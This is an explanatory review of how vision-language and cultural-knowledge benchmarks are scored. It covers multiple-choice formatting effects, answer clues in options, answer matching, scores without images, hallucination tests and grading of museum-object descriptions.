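The models' results suggest that the questions also contain clues. K-Viscuit has recognition questions, which ask what an image shows, and application questions, which require knowledge about what it shows. Nine of the 13 models did better on the application questions, although these should normally require recognition first. Park and colleagues suspect that recognising objects from varied cultures is inherently hard for models. The application questions are also about 50% longer, so their wording may help a model find the right option without identifying the object. GPT-4o, the best model with 89.5% overall, did better on recognition (92.4%) than on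 application (87.9%).

### Forty-eight ways to print the same options

A multiple-choice score also depends on formatting details that should not matter. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested seven open models on five sets of questions about images. They presented the options in 48 formats with the same meaning, combining four kinds of label (A, a, 1 or I), four kinds of punctuation around the label, and three ways of separating the options. They also rotated the order of the options to rule out a preference for a particular position.

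The models' ranks often changed with the format. On A-OKVQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy differed by almost 50 points between a format with labels such as "(a)" on separate lines and one with labels such as "A." separated by commas. This moved the model between second-last and first place. Rankings were more stable on HRBench-4K, a test with high-resolution images, and two of the other benchmarks had the same winner in every format.

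Much of the effect comes from the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. Some tokenizers split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the model has to answer with the token "A", which never appears in the prompt. When this happened, accuracy fell by an average of 43.4 points for LLaVA-1.5, 30.6 for LLaVA-OneVision and 18.3 for Qwen2-VL. Gemma 3, whose tokenizer always kept the letter separate, varied least in accuracy.

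The explanation is incomplete, because Qwen2.5-VL and Phi-4 lost no accuracy without the separate letter. Rosenthal and colleagues identified parts of the model that copy a label from the prompt into the answer. Accuracy was higher with labels that these parts focused on more clearly, and the correlation was 0.93 in each of two datasets. But each correlation is based on only four or five kinds of label, so it does not establish the cause.

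Larger models are not consistently more stable across formats. On V∗Bench, a test of small visual details, GPT-5.2-mini scored between 67.6% and 71.8% depending on the format, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored between 72.7% and 81.7%. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL varied much less, but still scored lower than the smaller one in seven of the 48 formats. The larger version of Gemma 3 was less stable than the smaller one, with accuracy varying by 5.9 points compared with 3.9. A difference of two or three points between models on a leaderboard may therefore reflect how the testers formatted the options.

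### Do the two formats rank models alike?

Rosenthal and colleagues also removed the options and had a language-model judge grade the free answers. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ number of pairs

It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. They report τ for three of the five datasets:

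| Dataset | Kendall's τ | Pairs of models in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | 0.09 | about 55% |
| HRBench-4K | 0.52 | about 76% |
| V∗Bench | 0.67 | about 83% |

On A-OKVQA, the multiple-choice ranking predicts which of two models gives better free answers little better than chance. But A-OKVQA is also where the standard format lowered scores most. Replacing it with a format that had worked well on HRBench-4K raised LLaVA-1.5's score by 65 points. Some of the disagreement between the rankings may therefore come from models that could not handle the option labels.

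Seven models are also too few for precise correlations. Two unrelated rankings of seven models would have a correlation of 0.52 or more, positive or negative, about one time in seven. The judge adds uncertainty, because the researchers did not systematically check its grades against human grades and it belongs to the same family as some of the models it graded. The study provides strong evidence that formatting can change a ranking, and weaker evidence on how well multiple choice predicts free answers.

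### Showing the options only at the end

Answer options could help a model while it looks for evidence or only when it gives its answer. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026), a study by the company OnDeck AI, separated these two effects using questions about videos.

On EgoSchema, a benchmark of long first-person videos, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 80.6% when given five answer options. Without options, it scored 22.6% according to one language-model judge and 30.2% according to another. When a third program matched those same open-ended answers to the closest of the five options, 73.9% were right.

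The judges compared each answer with the text of the correct option and rated it from 0 to 100. Piercy and colleagues counted ratings of 80 or more as correct. Gemini's average rating on EgoSchema was 58 with both judges, which means many of its answers were partly right but fell below the cut-off. EgoSchema often asks for a summary of a long activity, and a fair summary can mention different details from the answer key.

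The gap between scores with and without options depends heavily on the cut-off rating. Averaged over all the benchmarks, methods and judges in the study, it was 13 points with a cut-off of 50 and 42 points with a cut-off of 90.

To find out when options help, the researchers used agents, systems that search a video step by step with tools before answering. They call their procedure Option-Delayed Replay:

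1. The agent receives the question without options and searches the video until it is ready to answer.
2. The program saves everything the agent has written and found.
3. It returns to the last step, reveals the options and makes the agent choose one, with no further search.
4. In a variant, it reveals the options halfway through and lets the agent continue searching.

The table shows the results for Gaia, a proprietary agent, in percent. The second column gives the range between the two judges.

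| Benchmark | Free answer, judged | Free answer, matched to options | Options at the last step | Options from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 55.2–55.5 | 78.4 | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| EgoSchema | 18.2–24.2 | 72.8 | 80.8 | 81.0 |
| LVBench | 53.3–58.7 | 67.8 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| QBench-Video | 51.6–55.2 | 60.8 | 65.6 | 68.3 |
| Perception Test | 64.1–70.9 | 73.6 | 78.9 | 80.6 |
| Video-MME v2 | 35.6–41.6 | 47.2 | 66.6 | 67.8 |

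Revealing the options at the last step recovered most of the score. The same was true of two agents whose code is public, and all 18 combinations of agent and benchmark came within 3.4 points of the ordinary multiple-choice result. Revealing the options halfway changed which tools the agents used next, but did not lead them to other parts of the video or make them stop earlier. Resuming the saved searches without revealing the options did not systematically change accuracy, so the improvement came from the options and not from a second chance to answer.

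### Guessing, cueing and strict grading

Gaia's results let us divide the gap into steps. On EgoSchema, matching the free answers to the options recovered about 86% of the gap. Letting the agent choose an option at the end recovered almost all the rest, and showing it the options during the search added only 0.2 points. On Video-MME v2, matching recovered 21 to 36% of the gap, depending on the judge, and the final choice recovered 60 to 74%. Strict grading can therefore account for most of the gap, as on EgoSchema, or a much smaller share, as on Video-MME v2.

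Matching corrects for a strict judge, but it also gives the model some help from the options. If a model described the omelette in the WorldCuisines photograph as "a Chinese egg dish", a matching program would probably pick egg foo young, the only Chinese dish among the five options. The answer would get full credit even though the model had not named the dish. The share due to strictness alone is therefore smaller than these percentages suggest.

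The final choice involves cueing, in which the options remind the model of an answer it did not produce or help it rule out wrong ones. It also involves some guessing, but probably not much. The matching program found no suitable option for 4% of Gaia's free answers on EgoSchema and 8.9% on Video-MME v2. Choosing at random in these cases would add about one point on each benchmark, while the final choice recovered 8 points on EgoSchema and 19 on Video-MME v2.

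Blind guessing is usually the smallest part of the gap between scores with and without options for strong models, but it can be more than half of the gap for weak ones. How the rest divides depends on the questions. WorldCuisines and Afri-MCQA report both scores but no intermediate steps, so their results cannot show how often GPT-4o or Gemini recognised a dish or custom but described it in words the grader rejected. Running the matching and last-step tests on their images would show this.

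A model can also pick the correct option from the wording alone, without any knowledge of the subject. One EgoSchema question asks how a person works with "the clay and clay mould", and only one option mentions a clay mould. Another asks for two materials used to stir paint, and only one option names two. Gemini answered both correctly without the video. Last-step replay does not remove such clues, because the model still receives the options before it answers.

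### Finding the answer without the question

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct answer from the options alone, without seeing the question. They used a benchmark's own training set if it had one, and otherwise trained on half of the test set and measured accuracy on the other half.

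| Benchmark | Accuracy from options alone | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 83% | 50% |
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |
| SuperGPQA | 34% | 10% |
| MMMU-Pro | 51% | 10% |

MMMU-Pro is the most relevant because its questions are about images. The small model picked the right option half the time without seeing the image or the question, so the correct options must differ systematically from the wrong ones.

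Wrong options written by language models seem to make this worse. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options for MMLU-Pro, which extends MMLU from four options per question to ten. The trained model's accuracy from the options alone was slightly higher on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, even though more options should make guessing harder. Efforts to remove such patterns can also fail. From the options alone, the model scored 87% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and 93% on GoldenSwag, a cleaned version of it.

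These figures show that a model can be trained to find correct answers from patterns in the options, but they don't show that ordinary models do this. The same small model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone before this training and 41% after it. A model that also sees the question may answer it without relying on these patterns. But a developer who trains a model on many questions from the same source could unintentionally teach it to use them.

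Cultural benchmarks could have similar weaknesses. GPT-4-Turbo drafted options for K-Viscuit, and GPT-4.1 wrote the options on which M²CQA's false statements are based. Winata and colleagues chose each wrong dish in WorldCuisines for its similarity to the right one. The right dish may therefore often be the option most similar to the others, and a model could learn to detect this. Training a small model on the options alone would test each benchmark for such weaknesses with little compute.

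### Matching a free answer to a reference

Chandak and colleagues propose an alternative called answer matching, which is much like CulturalVQA's LAVE method. The tested model answers without options, and a second language model checks whether that answer means the same as the reference answer. This is easier than judging without a reference, because the second model doesn't have to work out the correct answer itself.

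The researchers measured how well several methods agreed with correct grading of the free answers, using Scott's π:

π = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table shows the results for hard mathematics questions, where a program can check the free-form answers exactly.

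| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Picking the most probable of the listed answers | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately, with credit only if all are right | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B matching answers to a reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matching answers to a reference | 0.98 |

The method with the lowest agreement closely resembles CVQA's "open-ended" test. Judging each option separately, as CulturalBench-Hard does, gave about the right overall accuracy (roughly 50%, compared with 52% for answer matching), but it often marked the wrong questions as answered correctly. A benchmark's average can therefore be realistic even when its results are wrong about which questions a model can answer without options.

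For two sets of questions with answers in ordinary language, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, people graded the free answers instead. Recent language models that checked answers against the reference agreed with the human graders almost as consistently as two people did. Removing the answer options also changed how several models ranked. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell by more than 20 points across models, so they still had room to improve on a test that looked nearly solved with options.

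These results may not carry over fully to cultural questions. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions with one correct answer that a person could give without seeing the options. This removed more than half of the questions and raised the share from science and mathematics. In cultural benchmarks, several answers are often right, as with the two ways of greeting people in Lebanon. The matching model would then need a list of acceptable answers. It would also have to determine whether two local names refer to the same thing, which is harder than checking whether two numbers are equal.

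The 79% agreement between the judge and people on GPT-4o's CulturalVQA answers shows how large the difference can be, although the judge was an older model. Chandak and colleagues argue that answer matching became reliable only with recent models, so the CulturalVQA comparison is worth repeating with a current model as judge. They did not test whether a model could fool the matcher, for example by giving several answers at once.

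### Where multiple choice works well

Multiple choice still has some advantages. Once a program has identified the chosen letter, it gives the same mark every time, at almost no cost. By contrast, the two judges' scores for identical free answers in Piercy and colleagues' study differed by up to 11.9 points. A team that lacks a good judge or speakers of the relevant language can still run a multiple-choice test and compare its results with other teams' results.

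Chandak and colleagues found that answer matching cost no more overall than multiple choice, because models wrote longer replies when they had options. The models often worked out an answer and then reconsidered it when it did not match any of the options.

Options also show how specific the answer should be. The question "What is this?" about a photograph of egg foo young could call for "food", "an omelette" or the name of the dish. A list of five dish names makes clear that the question calls for the name, so the tester doesn't have to decide whether "omelette" deserves credit.

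These strengths depend on careful construction. The official scoring program for QBench-Video accepts only a bare letter. On one run without video, it gave Gemini 17.3%, while a more lenient program gave the same answers 50.8%, mainly because the model had put its letters in brackets. Mistakes in the answer key can be just as harmful. For LVBench, 34 annotators rechecked 1,549 questions, dropped 19 as unanswerable and changed the answer key for 313 of the rest. In one question, two options both read "RACE TO RESCUE", but only one counted as right.

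A low multiple-choice score is often more informative than a high one. A model that cannot pick the right dish from five options is unlikely to name it unaided, provided the testers have ruled out a problem with the labels. A high score does not show whether the model could have written the name without the options.

Some applications require a model to choose from a fixed list. A restaurant's app may need to identify which menu item a photograph shows, and a museum may sort pictures into set categories. A multiple-choice test with the actual menu items or categories as options would measure that ability directly. If the model also has to answer freely, a tester can ask for a written answer first, save it, and then reveal the options. This adds only one short reply per question and shows which answers the model could produce and which it could only recognise.

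## Scores obtained without the image

Models can answer some questions about pictures without seeing them, and on some widely used benchmarks they keep most of their score when the images are removed. Testers therefore compare the ordinary score with a blind baseline, which is the score obtained without the images. CulturalVQA and M²CQA both included such checks, and M²CQA used its check to discard questions.

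### Describing a picture that nobody sent

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models 200 questions such as "What is the license plate number shown?" without attaching an image. The leading models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave the plate as BYR 3342, from Texas. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described a kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

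The researchers call such an answer a mirage. Benchmark prompts often include an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, and adding one raised the mirage rate to between 90 and 100% for most models. Mirages were less common in the companies' own apps than through the programming interfaces that testers use.

A mirage is a hallucination, since no image supports it, but the final answer can still match the answer key. Asadi and colleagues therefore tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Gemini Pro (2.5 and 3) on six benchmarks, with and without the images. MMMU-Pro has university-level questions, Video-MMMU and Video-MME use videos, and VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM cover radiology, microscopy and general medicine. They define:

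mirage score = accuracy without the image ÷ accuracy with the image

A model that gets 80% right with the images and 50% without them has a mirage score of 62.5% (50 divided by 80). The images add 30 points, less than the 50 it scored without them. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy without the images. The averages for single benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, with the medical ones near the top. Asadi and colleagues report that in every pairing of model and benchmark, the score without images was larger than what the images added.

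### What chance does to the ratio

The mirage score does not correct for lucky guesses. If the questions in the example have four options, guessing earns 25%. Subtracting that from both scores leaves 25 points without the images and 55 with them, a ratio of 45%. The images then account for 30 of the 55 points, which is more than half.

Guessing matters even more on VQA-RAD, where the questions are yes/no. Random guessing would get 50% of them right, so a model with 80% accuracy with the images would have a mirage score of 62.5% even if it had learned nothing from the text. Its blind score of 50% would also exceed the 30 points that the images add. The same is true of any model with a blind score of 50%, unless it gets everything right with the images.

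The paper also reports how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on three of the benchmarks. The table uses these counts for two of the models.

| Model and benchmark | With images | Without | Images add | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, MMMU-Pro | 76.0% | 47.9% | 28.1 | 63% |
| GPT-5.1, MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5% | 43.9% | 21.6 | 67% |
| GPT-5.1, MicroVQA | 61.5% | 43.8% | 17.7 | 71% |
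| Gemini 3 Pro, MMMU-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 36.4 | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MedXpertQA-MM | 77.8% | 37.9% | 39.9 | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MicroVQA | 68.8% | 32.1% | 36.7 | 47% |

In the last two rows, the images added more than Gemini 3 Pro scored without them, which contradicts the claim about every pair. The counts may come from a separate run. If guessing earns 25% on MMMU-Pro and 20% on the other two benchmarks, which have up to five options, the blind score's margin over chance is larger than the gain from the images in only five of the nine pairs. Every model still did much better than chance without the images.

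A ratio and a difference can also rank benchmarks differently. Suppose a model scores 80% with the images and 50% without them on one benchmark, and 40% and 20% on a harder one. The harder benchmark depends more on its images by the ratio, because the model keeps 50% of its score without them instead of 62.5%, but less by the difference, because the images add 20 points instead of 30. For Gemini 3 Pro, MicroVQA depends most on its images by the ratio and MedXpertQA-MM by the difference. Asadi and colleagues recommend the difference for future tests. Publishing both scores and the chance level would let readers calculate either measure.

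### Telling the model that the image is missing

A model's score without the image also depends on the prompt. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 questions from three benchmarks without the images. Its accuracy was lower on all three when they told it the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when they didn't mention the missing image. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 of 30 subject categories and higher in five. A tester who asks for a guess may therefore underestimate how many questions a model can answer without the image.

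Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. This suggests that the model had learned something about these tests in training, such as their typical answers or some of the questions. The prompts used for the main results also named the benchmark, so those blind scores may be higher than they would be with a user's wording.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, propose that blind answers come from two processes. In one, the model infers the answer from the text. In the other, it behaves as if it had an image and answers from that. To measure how much the text helps, they compare the probability of the correct answer a* given the question Q with its probability given only "What is the answer?" (Q∅):

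PHI = log p(a* | Q) − log p(a* | Q∅)

For Ovis2.5-2B, a small open model, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. With natural logarithms, this means the question text typically made the right answer about 3.3 times as likely on MMMU-Pro and a third less likely on VQA-RAD. Yet the model produced mirages on both. Removing hints from the questions might therefore reduce blind answers on MMMU-Pro but do little on VQA-RAD. Ben-Levi and colleagues call the two processes a hypothesis because they have not shown that either one causes the answers.

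### Removing questions that models can answer blind

As one remedy, Asadi and colleagues dropped every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 23 to 26% of each benchmark. With images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% on the full MicroVQA benchmark and 15.4% on the remaining questions.

Many of the dropped questions may have needed the image. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). With four options, the figure is 58%. The filtering also keeps questions on which each model's default answer is wrong. A model that cannot interpret a microscope image and falls back on its default will score zero on these questions, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The researchers advise using the filtered scores only to compare the models used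 in the filtering.

*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter that is less sensitive to luck. Five models each answered 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks eight times without the images. A question was dropped if more than half of its 40 answers were right, or more than 80% for yes/no questions. This removed 40.7% of the questions. Average accuracy without the images was 51.2% on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, and 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams.

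HallusionBench is among the 18, and the filter could break up its control pairs. When a question comes with an original and an edited picture, models answering without an image will tend to give the answer that fits the original. The filter may then drop the original and keep the edited copy.

### POPE with most of the image removed

POPE's questions about whether an object is in a photograph pass the ordinary blind test. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven open models scored 50 to 57% without the image, about the same as guessing. But the models did not need much of the image. When the researchers deleted 75% of the visual tokens at random, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B fell by only about 3%. Two larger models did slightly better with a quarter of the tokens deleted than with none deleted.

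This result alone is weak evidence against POPE. The encoder mixes information between neighbouring squares before the deletion, so the remaining tokens still contain some information from the deleted ones. People can also recognise a bus from a quarter of a photograph. Lan and colleagues therefore blacked out part of the image itself. In a separate test on 117 pictures, they replaced the object in the question with an unrelated one, which changed the correct answer from "yes" to "no".

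| Model | Accuracy, full image | Accuracy, 75% blacked out | Accuracy, no image | Wrong "yes" after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 81% | 50% | 35% |
| InternVL3-8B | 98% | 80% | 50% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94% | 80% | 57% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94% | 76% | 50% | 63% |

The last column is the most worrying. In a baseball scene, a model may still report a glove after the glove has gone, presumably because it infers one from the rest of the scene. Inferring an answer from the surroundings is often useful in a test of general knowledge, but it defeats the purpose of a hallucination test, which is meant to check whether the model's claims rest on what is visible. A model that guesses "glove" from the baseball field scores on POPE whenever a glove happens to be there, but the same habit produces a hallucination when there is none.

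Scores obtained without the image also affect research that uses POPE to check other methods. A developer who speeds up a model by discarding visual tokens could report almost unchanged accuracy on POPE and miss a loss of fine detail.

A yes/no score can hide a model's tendency to invent objects when it has no image. Lan and colleagues repeated the test with "unknown" as a third option. Six of the seven models never chose it when the image was missing, and most answered "no" to everything, which scores 50%. "No" is also literally true when there is no image. But when the researchers asked the same models to describe AMBER's pictures without supplying them, Qwen3-VL-8B invented objects in 95.5% of its descriptions, LLaVA-1.5-7B in 64.3%, and InternVL3-8B in none, perhaps because it declined to describe anything. The researchers warn that the scoring program may have contributed to the extreme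 values.

### A benchmark with a very low blind score

In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), Singla, Garg and colleagues report far lower scores without images than those in *Mirage*. They took 540 images and their questions from 21 existing benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each image. For one of the four, they gave Gemini only the image, not the original question. A language-model judge graded the answers. The table shows the results for three of the six open models tested without images.

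| Model | Original questions, with image | Original, without | Written from the image, with image | Written from the image, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3% | 8.7% | 42.0% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 39.8% | 5.4% | 15.2% | 2.6% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8% | 5.2% | 10.0% | 3.0% |

Across the six models, accuracy on the original questions was 40 to 69% with the image and 5 to 9% without it. On the questions written from the image, accuracy was 10 to 42% with the image and 2 to 4% without it. Writing questions from the image lowered the score without the image by only 2 to 5 points, so most of the contrast with *Mirage* must have another cause.

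The answer format is a likely reason for the difference. If most questions came with four options, guessing alone would earn 25%, well above the blind scores of 5 to 9%. Many of the source benchmarks require a number from a chart or a word on a sign, which nobody can guess without options. AI2D is also one of the sources, and its questions were the easiest to answer blind in Yuan and colleagues' audit. The models may also have declined to answer without an image, which the judge would mark as wrong, whereas the prompts in *Mirage* required a choice. Singla and colleagues also ran the blind test only on small open models, which have less knowledge than the four in *Mirage*. Testing the same models blind on the same questions, with and without options, would show how much the format contributes.

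Questions that models rarely answer correctly without the image can still be poor ones. Human reviewers corrected 42.8% of the answers Gemini gave to the questions it wrote from the image. Adding the image raised Phi-4's score by only 7 points on these questions, compared with almost 45 on the original ones, so they are a weak test of what that model can see.

### The same cultural fact in words and in a picture

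Blind baselines remove the image from a question. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *BLEnD-Vis*, instead ask about the same cultural fact with and without a picture. Their benchmark covers everyday life in 16 countries and regions and has 21,782 questions in each of three formats, all with four options. For a dish of spicy potatoes from Spain, the three would run roughly as follows:

- **Original text:** which of these foods do people eat in Spain?
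- **Rephrased text:** where do people eat spicy potatoes?
- **Picture:** where do people eat this food?

The table shows four of the 12 models. The last column is the share of questions a model would get right in both the rephrased and the picture format if its success in one were independent of its success in the other.

| Model | Original text | Rephrased text | Picture | Rephrased and picture both right | Expected if unrelated |
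|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.6% | 63.4% | 92.0% | 60.8% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 61.9% | 57.3% | 86.0% | 53.6% | 49% |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 54.3% | 52.6% | 54.4% | 37.2% | 29% |
| NVILA-2B | 40.1% | 43.6% | 42.8% | 23.6% | 19% |
| Average of all 12 | 54.0% | 52.0% | 69.8% | 42.2% | 37% |

On average, the models answered 42.2% of the questions correctly in both formats, only about five points more than if success in one format were unrelated to success in the other. GPT-4o, the best model, reached 60.8%. The text format limited its score, because it got only 63.4% of the rephrased questions right. Of the questions it answered correctly with the picture, it got about a third wrong when the text named the dish or object instead.

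Tan and colleagues suggest that pictures supply cultural cues that a short text lacks, but some of these cues may reveal the answer. An image generator made the pictures from prompts that included the region, which is also the answer to the question. As with CulturalVQA, a model could recognise the country from the background without knowing the dish. On a sample of 100 facts, three models averaged 74.7% with the generated pictures and 76.3% with real ones that people had chosen from the web. The generated pictures therefore do not seem unusually revealing, though the backgrounds of real photographs could also reveal the country.

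A blind baseline would not detect this shortcut, because the clue is in the image. A tester could keep the background and replace the dish with one from another country, much as Lan and colleagues replaced objects in POPE. If the model still answered "Spain", it would have recognised the setting rather than the food.

Average accuracy differs little between the two text formats, but the difference is large for some regions. Rephrasing raised accuracy for the United States from 64.9% to 77.4% and lowered it for North Korea from 49.5% to 35.5%. Tan and colleagues think that models may default to well-known countries when they are unsure where something comes from. The original questions name the country, so this tendency cannot affect accuracy on them. A cultural benchmark with only such questions would make the gap between the models' knowledge of the United States and of North Korea look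 smaller.

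## Written descriptions of cultural objects and how they are graded

A multiple-choice question about a dish has one right option. A user who uploads a festival photograph will usually get several sentences back, and these mix claims that need different kinds of checking. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model writes this about a photograph of Timkat, the Ethiopian Orthodox celebration of Epiphany:

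*A priest carries a wrapped object on his head under a red umbrella, surrounded by people in white. This is Timkat, a festival in December that commemorates the baptism of Jesus. The white clothes express the crowd's humility.*

In the photograph, the umbrella is green, and three drummers stand in front of the crowd.

| Claim | Kind | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A man carries a wrapped object on his head | Visible | Yes |
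| The umbrella is red | Visible | No, it is green |
| The people around him wear white | Visible | Yes |
| The man is a priest | Cultural fact | Yes |
| The festival is Timkat | Cultural fact | Yes |
| It commemorates the baptism of Jesus | Cultural fact | Yes |
| It takes place in December | Cultural fact | No, in January |
| The white clothes express humility | Interpretation | People may disagree |

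Anyone with the photograph can check the visible claims, but checking the cultural ones requires outside knowledge. The two kinds overlap, because the man's robe is visible but only someone who knows how Ethiopian priests dress can tell that he is a priest. The description also omits the drummers and doesn't explain that the wrapped object is a tabot, a consecrated tablet that represents the Ark of the Covenant and is the centre of the procession.

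THRONE, HQH and LAVE can each grade only part of a written description of a cultural object. Several newer benchmarks are designed to grade more of what a model writes.

### Five facts about a museum object

In *Pothen*, Jiang, Kabir and colleagues (2026) simplified the task by asking only for catalogue facts. They showed nine models photographs of 750 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty. For each object, the models filled in five fields in their own words: title, culture, period, origin and creator. A language-model judge compared each field with the museum's record.

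The models got 36 to 50% of the fields right on average, but got all five fields right for only 2 to 8% of the objects. One object was a butter pat, a small dish that the Union Porcelain Works made in the United States in 1885. GPT-4.1-mini called it French and dated it to the eighteenth century, while Qwen-VL-Max called it Japanese and Pixtral-12B called it Chinese. Jiang and colleagues say models make such mistakes because American makers often worked in styles that the models associate with other places.

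If success in each field were independent of the others, the models would have got all five right for only 0.6 to 3.1% of the objects. The researchers infer that models know a few objects as a whole. But success could also be linked across fields because culture and origin often have nearly the same answer, such as "Chinese" and "China", and because some objects are easier in every field. GPT-4.1-mini got all five fields right for 57 objects, but when the researchers asked it to identify specific objects, they could confirm only three of its answers. It therefore probably got few of the 57 right by recognizing the individual object.

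Two of the models scored 13 to 32 points lower on culture, period and origin when they were given only the museum's name and the object's title, without the photographs.

### Credit for admitting ignorance

The museums' records have no period for 78 of the objects, no origin for 114 and no creator for 126. Jiang and colleagues use these missing entries to test whether a model admits uncertainty. The table shows how the rule works for an object's origin.

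| Museum's record | "Unknown" | "Possibly France" | "France" |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rule discourages confident invention, but a model could get full credit on all the empty fields by putting "possibly" before every answer, and the judge's instructions include no penalty for doing so on the other fields. In practice, the models expressed uncertainty in 78 to 94% of the empty creator fields but only 42 to 56% of the empty origin fields.

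An empty field also doesn't mean that nobody knows the answer. All 126 empty creator fields come from the Metropolitan Museum, while the Getty's records always name a maker or state that the maker is unknown. A photograph doesn't show which practice the museum follows, and a model gets no credit for correctly naming a maker the museum hasn't recorded.

A model can earn credit for naming creators without knowing who made any of the objects. For 201 objects, the record lists the maker only as unknown, so "unknown" is the right answer. Together with the 126 empty fields, these would give a model that always answered "unknown" a score of about 44%, higher than any of the nine models scored with the photographs.

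GPT-4.1-mini did something close to this when it was given no photographs. It declined to name a creator about 97% of the time, and its creator score rose from 36.4% to 43.7%, but on the 423 objects with a named maker its score fell from 15.6% to 1.2%. Jiang and colleagues report separate scores for recorded and empty fields, which averaged 42% and 65%, but their overall scores combine the two.

Another way to reward honesty is to penalise wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "unknown" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. A model that is right with probability p then gains on average by answering only if:

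p − (1 − p)c > 0, or p > c ÷ (1 + c)

The model should answer when it is more than 50% sure if the penalty is 1 point, and when it is more than 75% sure if the penalty is 3 points. This rule requires a known answer to every question, so it would not work for the empty fields.

### How Pothen's judge was chosen

Jiang and colleagues compared four possible judges with human grading on 675 outputs, five from each model for each combination of region and object type. Two people graded each output independently, and a third settled their disagreements. This gave 3,187 graded fields. The table shows each judge's agreement with the final human grades, along with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance much as Scott's π does.

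| Grader | Agreement | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 89.5% | 0.79 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.8% | 0.75 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 86.0% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-30B | 84.4% | 0.68 |
| The two people with each other | 88.4% | 0.77 |

The researchers chose DeepSeek, which agreed with the final grades about as well as the two people agreed with each other. When they ran it again for the full benchmark, it changed 4.6% of its decisions on these fields, and κ fell to 0.76.

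DeepSeek and human graders agreed well on single fields, but this did not produce a reliable ranking of models. Among the 584 outputs for which people had graded all five fields, people judged 4.3% entirely right and DeepSeek judged 4.6% entirely right. But GPT-4.1-mini ranked first by human grades and Pixtral-12B ranked first by DeepSeek's, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.28. Each model had 50 to 75 such outputs, with no more than five entirely right, so one or two grading decisions could change its rank.

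The three human graders co-wrote the paper and had no special training in the cultures concerned. They checked whether an answer matched the museum's record, so κ does not measure how often the judge would recognise a mistake in the record or a correct answer missing from it.

### Turning a description back into a picture

A free description has no fields to compare with a record. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Polytropos*, therefore turn descriptions back into pictures and check whether the object's culture is still recognisable:

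1. A model describes a museum object, using photographs and catalogue information.
2. An image generator draws a picture from the unchanged description, without access to the photographs.
3. GPT-4.1-mini names the culture, using only the new picture.
4. A DeepSeek judge compares that answer with the museum's record.
5. GPT-4.1-mini also names the culture from the original photograph, as a control.

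The study, published in November 2026, covers 374 objects and 1,870 descriptions from five models. The researchers began with 15 models but dropped ten, including GPT-5.4, because too many of their descriptions failed a check for grammar, coherence and completeness. The table shows results, in percent, for the 230 objects that also had descriptions written by museum curators.

| Writer | Kept: right from both | Lost: right from photograph only | Gained: right from new picture only | Right from neither |
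|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 42.6 | 10.4 | 15.2 | 31.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0 | 10.0 | 11.3 | 35.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 41.3 | 11.7 | 11.3 | 35.7 |
| Curators | 41.3 | 11.7 | 10.9 | 36.1 |

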